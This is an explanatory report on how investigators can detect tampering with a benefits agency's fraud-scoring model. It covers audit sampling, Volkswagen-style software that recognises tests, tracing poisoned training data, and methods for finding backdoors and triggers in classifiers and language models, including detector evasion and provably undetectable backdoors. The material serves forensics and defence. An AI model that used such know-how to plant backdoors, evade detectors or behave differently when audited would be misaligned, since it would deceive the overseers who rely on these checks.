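If 1% of decisions were altered, the investigator needs a sample of about 300 claims. If the insider altered 50 out of 100,000, the formula gives about 6,000. The exact answer is slightly lower, about 5,800, because the investigator never draws the same claim twice, so each clean claim drawn slightly raises the share of altered claims among those left. A sample of 300 would have only about a 14% chance of including any of the 50. If a sample of that size is clean, it is good evidence that nobody altered as many as 1% of the decisions, but weak evidence against smaller schemes.

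The amount of checking depends on what the investigator suspects. If the insider swapped the model or cancelled flags, a computer can rerun the approved model on all 100,000 claims instead of a sample. If the insider falsified incomes before scoring, the rerun will reproduce the false result, so someone has to compare each sampled claim with an independent record. If that comparison exposes only half of the altered claims, the required sample rises to about 11,300.

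Other evidence can reduce the sample needed. If the database's edit history shows that someone changed the income on 10,000 claims shortly before scoring, and all 50 altered claims are among them, a random sample of about 580 of those 10,000 is enough.

The investigator will also find honest mistakes. If 1% of claims contain one, a sample of 5,800 will include about 58 honest mistakes and only about three of the insider's errors. The investigator would then need to check whether any of the errors have something in common, such as the same employee or bank account.

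### Software that recognises a test

Software can behave differently when it detects a test, so sending invented claims through the system can mislead investigators, even though it may seem easier than finding old ones. Volkswagen used such software to cheat on diesel emissions tests. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. The software detected the schedule and ran the full pollution controls during the test, then reduced them on the road.

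In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported emissions they had measured with portable instruments on cars in ordinary driving. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) then documented the mechanism from the code in the engine controllers. The software tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and checked whether the distance stayed within the narrow limits expected in a standard test. The paper's analysis of about 900 versions of engine software found a potential cheating function in more than 400. The road measurements had shown that the car behaved differently outside the test, but researchers needed the code to explain how.

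A tampered benefits system could be programmed to recognize auditors' test claims and handle them correctly. The invented claimants might have round-number incomes and no payment history, or their claims might all arrive from the auditors' account on a Sunday. Testing with invented claims would also miss a backdoor unless one of the claims happened to contain its trigger.

Stored real claims are better evidence on both counts. The system processed them when real money was at stake, and its behaviour during a later test can't change those decisions. If accomplices have already used the backdoor, their claims also contain the trigger, even if the investigator doesn't yet know what it is. The investigator should rerun the stored claims on a separate, trusted copy of the approved model and compare the results with the decisions on file. If they were rerun on the suspect system, the software could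 recognise the test, at least from the old dates.

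## Can poisoned training data be traced from a bad decision?

If someone poisoned the training data before officials approved a model, rerunning the approved model only repeats the wrong decision, so the investigator has to look for the cause in the training data. Working back from a wrong output to the training examples that caused it is called traceback. Researchers have developed it on laboratory models they poisoned themselves, mostly image-recognition models.

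### What an investigator needs

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) defined the problem in *Poison Forensics* and proposed the first method for solving it. The method assumes an investigator who starts with the exact input and output of one decision known to be wrong, and who also has the model's weights, the training program and all the training data.

An agency may struggle to find a bad decision to trace. At the benefits agency, the backdoor makes fraudulent claims look honest, so nobody investigates them and nobody complains. The agency might hear of one from a bank or from an accomplice who confesses. Even a clean model misses some fraud, so the agency needs a claim that used the backdoor. It must also have stored that claim exactly as the model scored it. If a clerk has since corrected the odd spelling of the employer's name, the record no longer contains the trigger.

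The training data can be just as hard to get. An agency that regularly retrains its model needs the dataset used to train the version that made the decision, and may have to go back several versions to find it. The agency may have deleted old claims to protect people's privacy, or a vendor may have trained the model and kept the data. The agency also needs separate proof that the stored dataset is the one used to train the model.

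### Discarding the innocent groups

Poisoned examples work together. Removing one of them usually changes very little, and there are far too many possible combinations to test them all. Shan and colleagues therefore sort the examples into groups and rule out one group at a time. At the benefits agency, the method would work like this:

1. For each claim in the training data, a program calculates how the weights would shift if the model unlearned that claim, meaning that it came to consider "fraud" and "no fraud" equally likely for it.
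2. The program divides the claims into two groups, so that claims with similar shifts are together.
3. It makes the model unlearn one group through a short round of extra training, while keeping what the model learned from all the other claims. Then it runs the known bad claim again.
4. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the program discards that group as innocent and divides the remaining claims again.
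5. When it can't divide or discard any more, the claims that are left are the suspects.

The test in step 4 works because clean examples don't teach the model the wrong answer, and may even make it less likely. In one image experiment, the poisoned model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean group of examples raised this to about 98%, while unlearning the poisoned group reduced it to about 0.1%.

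Shan and colleagues tested the method on six attacks. Three put false labels on the planted examples. The other three, called clean-label attacks, leave the labels correct and alter only the examples, which makes them harder to spot. In the table, precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged.

| Attack | What the attacker plants | Precision | Recall |
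|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Photos with a yellow square and a false label | 99.1–99.5% | 98.9–99.1% |
| Trojan | Faces with a computer-designed patch and a false label | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical Backdoor | Faces wearing glasses, with a false label | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Correctly labelled photos with invisible changes | 98.4–99.3% | 96.8–97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | Correctly labelled photos with a different kind of invisible change | 99.1–99.7% | 96.8–97.9% |
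| Malware Backdoor | Program files with a chosen set of features, labelled harmless | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Each figure is an average over 1,000 wrong decisions, and the ranges cover two datasets. The often-quoted 98.4% precision and 96.8% recall are the lowest averages for any task. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

Attackers who knew about the method could try to evade it by making the poison resemble clean data, but this weakened the attack. In the Trojan test, one such attempt cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, and the method still traced the poison with 95.9% precision.

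The method can also suggest that poisoning was not the cause. An ordinary mistake depends on the training data as a whole, so unlearning either of the first two groups should affect it, and the program then has nothing to discard. In about 2,500 tests on ordinary mistakes and on inputs designed to fool a clean model, the method never identified poisoning as the cause.

These results come from favourable conditions. In the three attacks with false labels, poison made up 10% of the training data, far more than a careful insider would plant.

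### Scoring each example

Influence estimation gives every training example a score for its contribution to one particular decision. A common version uses checkpoints saved during training. At each checkpoint, the investigator calculates two gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how the weights would have to change to fit a given example better. One gradient is for the training example and the other is for the bad decision. If they point in the same direction, learning from the example also pushed the model towards the bad decision. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

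influence = Σ η (g₁ · g₂),

where the sum runs over the checkpoints, η is the size of the training steps, g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients, and the dot product is large when both gradients are long and point the same way.

In Shan and colleagues' tests, an older version had precision and recall below 69% on one of the simplest attacks. On a dataset of 1.3 million images, it was still running after 15 days on four processors.

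Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found one reason why standard methods for estimating a training example's influence often fail. Once a model has learned an example well, the gradient for that example becomes very small, and so does its influence score. Models tend to learn poisoned examples especially quickly and confidently, so the standard methods give low scores to the examples an investigator is looking for. To show this, they added 150 images of handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photos of frogs and airplanes. The trained models classified every new zero as an airplane, but none of the standard methods consistently ranked the planted zeros among the five most influential examples.

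Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. In a language model with 125 million weights, the corrected scores almost perfectly identified 50 poisoned texts among about 67,000. That is only 0.07% of the dataset, which is much closer to what an insider might plant. In the image tests, the corrected scores found most of the poison but not all.

Influence scores can also help an agency that has many doubtful decisions and doesn't know which of them used a backdoor. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the targets of an attack have unusually many highly influential training examples. An investigator with 500 suspicious claims could rank them by how many such examples each one has and check the highest-ranked claims first.

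All these calculations use the gradients of a neural network, so an agency whose model is a set of decision trees, such as one built with XGBoost, would need a different version.

### The trouble with unbalanced data

Both approaches can go wrong when one label is much more common than the others. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem in models that several parties train together without sharing their data. Suppose ten regional benefits agencies build a fraud model this way. In each round, every agency trains the model on its own claims and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which averages them. If one agency poisons the model, the investigator can't inspect that agency's claims.

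The FLForensics method looks for the malicious party rather than the poisoned examples. During training, the server regularly saves the shared model and each party's changes to it. After a bad decision, the method scores each party by how strongly its changes pushed the model towards that decision.

Using this score alone, investigators would accuse some honest parties. Data from a region with almost no fraud pushes the model towards "no fraud" on every claim, including the one it got wrong. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, using a random input with the same label. The region with little fraud scores high both times, while the poisoner scores high only on the bad decision.

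Most tests had 100 parties, 20 of them malicious. FLForensics classified every party correctly in 11 of 15 combinations of attack and dataset, and at least 95% in the other four. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged nine or ten of the 80 honest parties as malicious in each attack on the main image dataset.

Jia and colleagues then showed that the same confusion arises when one organisation holds all the data. They took 20,431 images from ten classes of very different sizes and added a trigger to 10% of them to make the model assign images with the trigger to one of the larger classes.

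| Method | Clean images wrongly flagged | Poisoned images missed |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 18.9% | 0% |
| Corrected influence scores, with clustering | 19.1% | 0% |
| FLForensics, random comparison image | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| FLForensics, real comparison image | 0.2% | 0% |

Poison Forensics flagged all of the roughly 2,000 poisoned images in the dataset, but it also wrongly flagged about 3,500 of the 18,400 or so clean ones. Only about 37% of the images it flagged were poisoned, compared with more than 98% in the original tests.

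Fraud data are unbalanced in this way. Few claims are fraudulent, and the insider at the benefits agency wants the model to output "no fraud", the more common label. Suppose the insider planted 50 of the 100,000 claims in the training data. At the error rates in the table, Poison Forensics would flag about 18,900 honest claims, and FLForensics would flag between 200 and 800.

The real numbers could be quite different. Jia and colleagues tested only one attack on one set of images, and they were comparing their own method with its rivals. They also had to add their own procedure for turning influence scores into a list of suspect training examples. An agency could measure its own error rate by planting marked claims in a copy of its training data, training a test model on it and checking which claims the traceback flags.

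A long list of suspect claims is a serious problem only if people have to check it by hand. If the insider invented the planted claims, a computer can check the list against the payment files, but it could do that for all 100,000 claims without any traceback. Traceback is more useful when the planted examples are real claims with false labels, because someone then has to read each case file to find out what happened.

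### Code models and document stores

A different approach searches the training data for examples that resemble the bad output, without using the model's weights. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, designed CodeTracer for language models that suggest computer code, where an attacker may have planted training files that teach the model to write insecure programs. Given one insecure suggestion, a separate language model first describes what makes it dangerous and which disguises an attacker might use. A search program then picks the 500 training files with the most similar code. Finally, the separate model reads each of these files and judges whether it does the same dangerous thing.

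The main tests covered eight attacks and three kinds of insecure code, usually with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while Poison Forensics, an older method, missed 17% to 89%. Gao and colleagues attribute the older method's failure to poisoned code that looks too ordinary to form a separate group. Tracing one bad suggestion with CodeTracer took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents.

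CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, a false positive rate that the paper rounds to 0.00. In tests with only 20 poisoned files, more than half of the files it flagged were clean. These errors do little harm if the aim is to repair the model, since a developer can delete a few dozen extra files, and deleting everything CodeTracer flagged cut the attacks' success rates to 3% or less. They matter much more if each file is linked to a named person. CodeTracer also never tests whether a file affected the model, so an honest programmer who once wrote careless code resembling the poisoned code could become a suspect.

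A fraud score contains much less to search for than a piece of code does, but the bad claim itself may contain more. An investigator who notices the odd spelling of the employer's name can search the training data for it in seconds, and should do this before trying any of the more elaborate methods.

Some systems look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The language model that drafts recommendations for the benefits agency might use the agency's policy manual this way. An insider could then change the model's recommendations by adding a false page to the manual, without touching the training data.

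Tracing this kind of poison should be easier. If the system logs which pages it looked up for each answer, there may be only a handful to check. The investigator can remove one page, ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes, without retraining the model. A method called ContextCite does this systematically by leaving out random subsets of the pages and measuring how the answer's probability changes.

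Gao and colleagues describe two methods designed for poisoned document stores. RAGForensics (2025) fetches the documents most relevant to the bad answer and has a language model judge whether each one is poisoned. It removes those that are and repeats the search until only harmless documents remain. RAGOrigin (2026) scores each document by its effect on both the search and the answer, then uses how the scores cluster to set the cut-off between poisoned and harmless documents. When Gao and colleagues applied RAGOrigin to the training files of code models, it missed between 46% and 94% of the poisoned ones. RAGOrigin was not built for training data, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would work on a policy manual. But it does show that an agency needs to know whether the poison is in the training data or the document store before choosing a method.

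### How little poison is enough

Having staff read a sample of the training data works only if the attacker planted a lot of poison, and an attacker may not need to. In experiments published in 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This contradicts the assumption that an attacker has to control a fixed percentage of the data. The backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input, so a subtler one might need more poisoned documents.

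A checker has to read roughly 3/k of the dataset to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of k planted examples, according to the sampling formula used for past decisions.

| Planted examples | Size of dataset | Examples to read |
|---|---|---|
| 20 code files, as in the CodeTracer tests | 80,020 | About 11,100 |
| 50 texts, as in Hammoudeh and Lowd's test | 67,399 | About 3,900 |
| 250 documents | 10 million (invented for illustration) | About 119,000 |

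If the dataset doubles in size, the checker has to read twice as much, but the attacker may not have to plant any more poisoned records. The checker must also recognise those records, and a poisoned claim with a misspelt employer looks as if it just contains a typing error.

### Who planted the data, and why

A successful traceback produces a list of training examples. To connect them to a person, the agency needs a reliable record of where each one came from, and Shan and colleagues consider protecting such records an unsolved problem. Even if all 50 planted claims came from one data scientist's account, the data scientist may have imported them in good faith from a contractor's file. FLForensics gets closer to a culprit because it identifies a party instead of training examples, but an outsider may have taken over that party's computers.

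Traceback also can't show whether the wrong labels were deliberate. Suppose a hurried caseworker closed 50 similar fraudulent claims as honest. The effect on the model would be the same as if someone had poisoned the data on purpose, and traceback would flag the same claims. To tell a mistake from tampering, an investigator would have to look at how the claims were labeled, for example whether someone changed all 50 labels the night before retraining.

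Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could also use traceback to frame someone, in a "false flag" attack, by designing a bad decision so that the method blames an innocent supplier of data. They expect this to be difficult without access to the training data, but an insider may have that access. They want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. An investigator could also repeat the traceback from several bad decisions that came to light in different ways, since the attacker is unlikely to have staged all of them.

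## Can a backdoor be found by examining the model?

An investigator may have only the model file and a suspicion that it contains a backdoor, without the known wrong decision that traceback starts from. There are two main ways to examine the file. The investigator can look for unusual patterns in the model's weights, which is called weight analysis, or run the model and search for an input that activates the backdoor, which is called trigger inversion. Almost all the evidence on how well these methods work comes from laboratory models in which researchers planted the backdoors.

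### Weights that stand out

Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model breaks each employer's name into three-letter pieces and has one weight for each of 10,000 possible pieces. To score a claim, it adds up the weights that apply, and the total is the logarithm of the odds of fraud. In 20 earlier versions that the agency trusts, the weight for one rare piece averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the suspect model, it is −3.

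That is 15 standard deviations below the usual value. By chance, the most extreme of 10,000 weights might be about five standard deviations out, but not 15. The weight is also large enough to protect a claimant. Subtracting 3 from the logarithm of the odds divides the odds by about 20, so a claim with a 90% probability of fraud drops to 31%.

A neural network spreads what it has learned over many weights, so a backdoor rarely shows up in a single number. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how investigators can instead summarise each layer with statistics such as its largest weight, average weight and overall size. They then train a second program on the statistics of many models, some clean and some backdoored, until it can tell the two kinds apart.

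This is fast and doesn't require running the suspect model. But it needs a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. It also works less well on a large network with a simple task, because a backdoor can be hidden in many tiny changes across the spare weights.

### Searching for the trigger

In trigger inversion, the investigator might start with 200 claims that the model flags as fraud. A program then looks for the smallest change that makes the model clear all of them. It minimises

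(average error over the changed claims) + λ × (size of the change),

where the error is low when the model answers "no fraud" and λ determines how strongly the search favours small changes. With a clean model, the program may have to halve everyone's income and erase their previous overpayments. With the backdoored model, it finds that two different letters in the employer field are enough. The investigator can then try the odd spelling on other claims.

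The search for a trigger is easiest with images, because a program can adjust each pixel slightly and check whether the model's answer moves in the right direction. Even with images, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods usually depend on specific assumptions. Many rely on the trigger being a small patch, for instance, so they can miss one that tints the whole picture.

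Language models are much harder to search because a program can't adjust a word slightly, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about six billion billion possible four-token triggers. The investigator also may not know what harmful output to search for, since a language model can produce any text, while a fraud model has only two possible answers.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

The largest trial of both approaches was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. The programme was meant for buyers who receive a finished model and can't inspect its training. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing, but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

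The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, research teams used the labelled models they received to develop a detector, then sent it to NIST, which ran it on hidden models on machines with no network connection. The teams therefore couldn't study the hidden models by hand. But they could submit a new version about every 12 hours and gradually adjust a detector to suit the hidden models, so NIST kept a further set of models to measure this effect.

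The main measure of success in later rounds was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows results from two kinds of weight analysis and the best result Reese and colleagues list for other methods in the same round.

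| What the models did | Statistics of the weights | Simple classifier on the weights themselves | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect malicious PDF files | 0.99 | not listed | not listed |
| Find objects in photographs | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Steer through a simple maze | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Steer through a randomly changing maze | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
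| Detect malicious Android apps | 0.99 | not listed | not listed |
| Detect traffic from hijacked computers | 0.72 | not listed | not listed |

Weight analysis did best when the models were small and the teams had plenty of labelled models to learn from. The PDF and Android models were small, and the teams had 120 labelled models of each kind. The network-traffic models were larger, and the teams had only 48. The report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, but it needs far more computing power.

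How someone made the backdoored model also affects which approach works. If they fine-tuned a public model, an investigator can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. If they trained the model from scratch, there is no original to subtract, and a separately trained clean model is a poor substitute because even two clean models may have completely different weights. Trigger inversion is more useful in that case.

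Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable work. An agency therefore can't assume that a detector that scores extremely well on photographs will work on benefit claims.

### Triggers that nobody planted

False positives were "a major issue" throughout TrojAI. A badly trained model may consistently misjudge one kind of input, which looks much like the effect of a backdoor. The testers tried to make their models as accurate as possible so that detectors wouldn't learn to find badly trained models instead of backdoored ones, but detectors still confused the two in some cases.

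Even an accurate model can have a trigger that nobody planted. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, a model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Someone who discovers this shortcut can exploit it just like a backdoor. In a fraud model, the shortcut might be the name of an employer whose workers all happened to file honest claims in the years used for training. A search for triggers would find that name, and adding it to a claim would make the model treat the claim as honest every time.

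A working trigger therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not that anyone tampered with it. The investigator has to look for the phrase in the training data and find out how it got there. The weakness is probably an accident if the search turns up 40 real workers at a real company, but probably not if it turns up 40 claimants who match no payment record.

### A language model that leaks its trigger

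Only 194 of TrojAI's models were in its rounds for large language models. The report calls large language models an unsolved security challenge and says that their many possible inputs make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Detection was easy in one early round because the testers had used fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" as triggers. When someone typed the first word, the model tended to complete the phrase because it had seen it so often during the poisoning.

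Less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that exploits the same habit. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings. The model often reproduces pieces of its training data, including poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
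2. A program searches the output for strings of characters that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. The scanner puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten pieces that look most like triggers.
4. It then compares the model's answers with and without each piece. If any piece changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

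The score in step 3 combines three signs:

L = γA + δE + ζD.

A measures how much attention the model gives to the candidate while processing the question, meaning how strongly the candidate influences that processing. With a real trigger, A is low because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. E is the randomness of the answer, which drops when the backdoor forces a particular response. D is the average log probability of the model's normal answer, which also drops. The other symbols are fixed weights for these signs, and the scanner looks for the candidate with the lowest total.

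Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked.

In the main test, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to give one fixed, hostile reply, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either didn't stand out in the leaked text or wasn't among the final ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure computer code when they saw a certain year, but for this test Bullwinkel and colleagues had to give step 4 a measure designed for insecure code.

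An agency would face the same problem if a backdoor in the model that drafts benefit recommendations produced differently worded letters that all recommend payment. To detect it, the agency would need to compare the recommendations rather than the wording. It would also need the model's weights, so it couldn't scan a model that a vendor keeps on its own computers. Microsoft advises using the scanner as one of several defences and notes that it may miss other types of backdoor.

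### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

Some backdoors leave little memorised text for a scanner to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose comparing the suspect with a model that has learned to imitate it. They start with a public model that they believe is clean, and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and calculate

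s = Σ ‖h(imitation) − h(suspect)‖,

where h stands for the activations in one layer and the sum covers all layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something that the imitation never learned.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activations, prompts with this trigger were about 204 standard deviations above normal, while prompts that came close without setting off the backdoor were 3.7 above. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger can use these near misses to see which topics make the model behave strangely.

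The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by their scores and measured how close the relevant groups were to the top. A perfect ranking gets 1. The Harry Potter model got 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A model with a fixed trigger word, like those in Microsoft's main test, got only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen to be close to some of the triggers.

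An agency could use its stored claims instead of inventing such prompts, since those claims already contain the trigger if accomplices have used the backdoor. It could then give the highest-scoring claims to a caseworker to review. A high score doesn't prove tampering, and some of these claims may be unusual for other reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues also used the method to look for political censorship and deliberate underperformance.

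Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found a way to identify part of a trigger without running the suspect at all. The investigator needs the original model that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect, along with at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method works like this:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect's to find out what the fine-tuning changed.
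2. For each token in the vocabulary, calculate how strongly the change affects the way the early layers process it.
3. Do the same for the clean versions. Then calculate z = (σ − μ)/s, where σ is the effect in the suspect, μ is the average effect in the clean versions and s is its standard deviation.
4. Report the ordinary word or word fragment with the highest z.

The comparison in step 3 is essential because fine-tuning tends to strongly affect the same tokens whatever the model is learning. Without the comparison, the ranking mostly reflects the original model.

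In one example, the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which made the model agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar tested it on 14 ordinary backdoored models, using fresh triggers and two types of small language model, and it identified part of the trigger in all of them. It always returns some token, even for a clean model, so the investigator needs a further test to tell whether a backdoor exists. One such test flagged none of six clean models.

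Nobody yet knows whether this works on much larger models. Khilar cites earlier research in which a different kind of weight analysis had an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a model to defeat it, and Khilar showed that this needn't make the backdoor less effective. But if an agency kept a model from 2024, investigators can examine it with a detector from 2026, which the attacker could not have trained against. The newer detector may still miss a backdoor by chance, and mathematical proofs show that some backdoors are impossible to find.

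### If the investigator already has a clue

Researchers have also tried to find the internal signals that a backdoor uses. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that these signals separated inputs with a trigger from other inputs almost perfectly in models with one billion and eight billion weights. But the researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the signals. An investigator who had discovered a trigger could use the same technique to look for other claims that set off the backdoor.

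Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a small model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The best signal flagged 125 of the 500 test inputs that contained the trigger and none of the 2,000 that didn't. This was the highest possible result, because the scoring method allowed each signal to flag only 5% of the 2,500 inputs. Kumar used the known triggers to choose the best signal, so the test doesn't show that an investigator could have found that signal without them.

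Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to work out its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do this for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a government office uses Microsoft's scanner on 10,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor. If the scanner detects backdoors as often as in the main test, it will find about 88 of them. It may also flag some of the 9,900 clean models, but a test on only 13 clean models is too small to estimate reliably how many.

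If the scanner wrongly flags a fraction f of clean models, the chance of no false alarms in 13 tests is (1 − f)¹³, which equals 5% when f is about 0.206. The test result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, the office would get about 2,040 false alarms along with the 88 correct ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

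The true rate could be far lower. The table shows the probability that an alarm is correct at several false positive rates, assuming the scanner detects 88% of backdoors.

| False positive rate | 1 model in 100 has a backdoor | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 4% | 32% | 81% |
| 5% | 15% | 66% | 95% |
| 1% | 47% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Khilar's test on six clean models shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false positive rate is no higher than 39%. To show with the same confidence that it is no higher than 1%, researchers would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. For 0.1%, they would need about 3,000.

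The right-hand column better fits an investigator who already has good reason to suspect a particular model, perhaps because its hash doesn't match or a colleague has confessed. An alarm then adds a lot to the case for tampering, even if the scanner is mediocre. But if the office routinely scanned every model in government, it would need a plan for checking the alarms before it accused anyone.

Microsoft's scanner makes that easier because it supplies a candidate trigger phrase. Staff can try the phrase on new inputs and search the training data for it. A detector that produces only a suspicion score gives them much less to follow up.

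If an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a backdoor, a clean scan still leaves an 11% to 13% chance, depending on the scan's false positive rate. These figures apply only to backdoors like those in the test.

### Models small enough to read

Many agencies use much simpler models than these to turn a table of facts about each person into a score. The closest test in TrojAI was the PDF round, in which each model had two to seven layers and received 135 numbers describing a file. To plant a backdoor, the testers set three to 30 of the most important numbers to particular values.

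The best result in the table for that round was 0.99, but another team's methods scored between 0.67 and 0.91 on the same task. An agency also wouldn't start with 120 labelled models. It could train 60 clean versions and 60 with backdoors, since a small model may take only minutes to train. The resulting detector would be best at finding the kinds of backdoor the staff had thought of.

The agency may not need a detector if its algorithm is a single decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the claimant's income is below 900 a month, that leads to a score. A tree with five levels of questions has at most 32 end points, and a caseworker could read all of them in an afternoon. If the tree exempts claims with an odd employer spelling, one of its questions has to pick out that spelling. Khilar cites a supporting theoretical result, in which a defender detects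 backdoors in decision trees from their structure, without running them.

Programs such as XGBoost add up the results of many trees. A model with 500 trees, each with six levels of questions, can have 32,000 end points, too many for a person to read. But a computer can list every question about the employer field, and every end point that sharply lowers the score but applies to very few past claims.

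This can miss a backdoor that depends on a combination of ordinary facts, such as three children, a rent of exactly 612 and a payment on the ninth of the month. Each question would look harmless on its own, and each tree might lower the score only slightly. If the model is small, the investigator can search for such combinations by trying them all. With ten fields and ten possible values for each, there are 120,000 ways to set three of the fields. Trying all of them on 200 flagged claims takes 24 million scores, which an ordinary computer could calculate in minutes or hours. With 135 fields, there would be about 400 million combinations, and the investigator would need a more selective search.

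## Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

Trying every combination of facts works only on small models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would escape every practical test, including tests nobody has invented yet.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out a tiny change to any customer's application, such as a few cents in the amount requested, that guarantees approval. It then sells this service to customers. The vendor of a benefits agency's fraud model could sell the same service.

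### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with the attacker's. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test an investigator could feasibly run, the difference

|P(alarm on a model from the attacker's procedure) − P(alarm on a model from the honest one)|

is negligible. A test is feasible if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power as the model grows.

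A scanner that flags 88% of models with an undetectable backdoor must also flag almost exactly 88% of clean models. An investigator who thinks there is a 50% chance of such a backdoor before the scan should therefore still think so afterwards, whatever the result.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that only submit inputs and read outputs cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if even tests that use the complete model, including all the weights, cannot detect it. Both definitions concern only what an investigator can learn from the model, so other evidence, such as an email, a payment or a confession, could still expose the attacker.

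### A signature inside the claim

One of the constructions works on any model. The attacker adds a component that checks whether one part of each input is a valid digital signature of another part. If it is, the component overrides the model's output. Otherwise, it leaves the output unchanged.

Unlike the odd employer spelling, which is the same in every fraudulent claim, a signature differs from claim to claim, so blocking one doesn't block the next. Someone who has seen many signatures still can't produce a new one without the secret key. If forging a signature takes 2¹²⁸ attempts, a typical security level, a computer making a trillion attempts a second would need about ten billion billion years.

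The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Digital signatures in general depend on the same assumption.

This backdoor is only black-box undetectable, meaning that it can't be found just by running the model on inputs and checking the outputs. An investigator with the model file might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. That could be enough to show tampering, even if the investigator couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. The signature also has to fit in the claim. A common type is 64 bytes long, which is hard to hide in small changes to the amounts and spellings on a short form but easy to hide in an uploaded photo.

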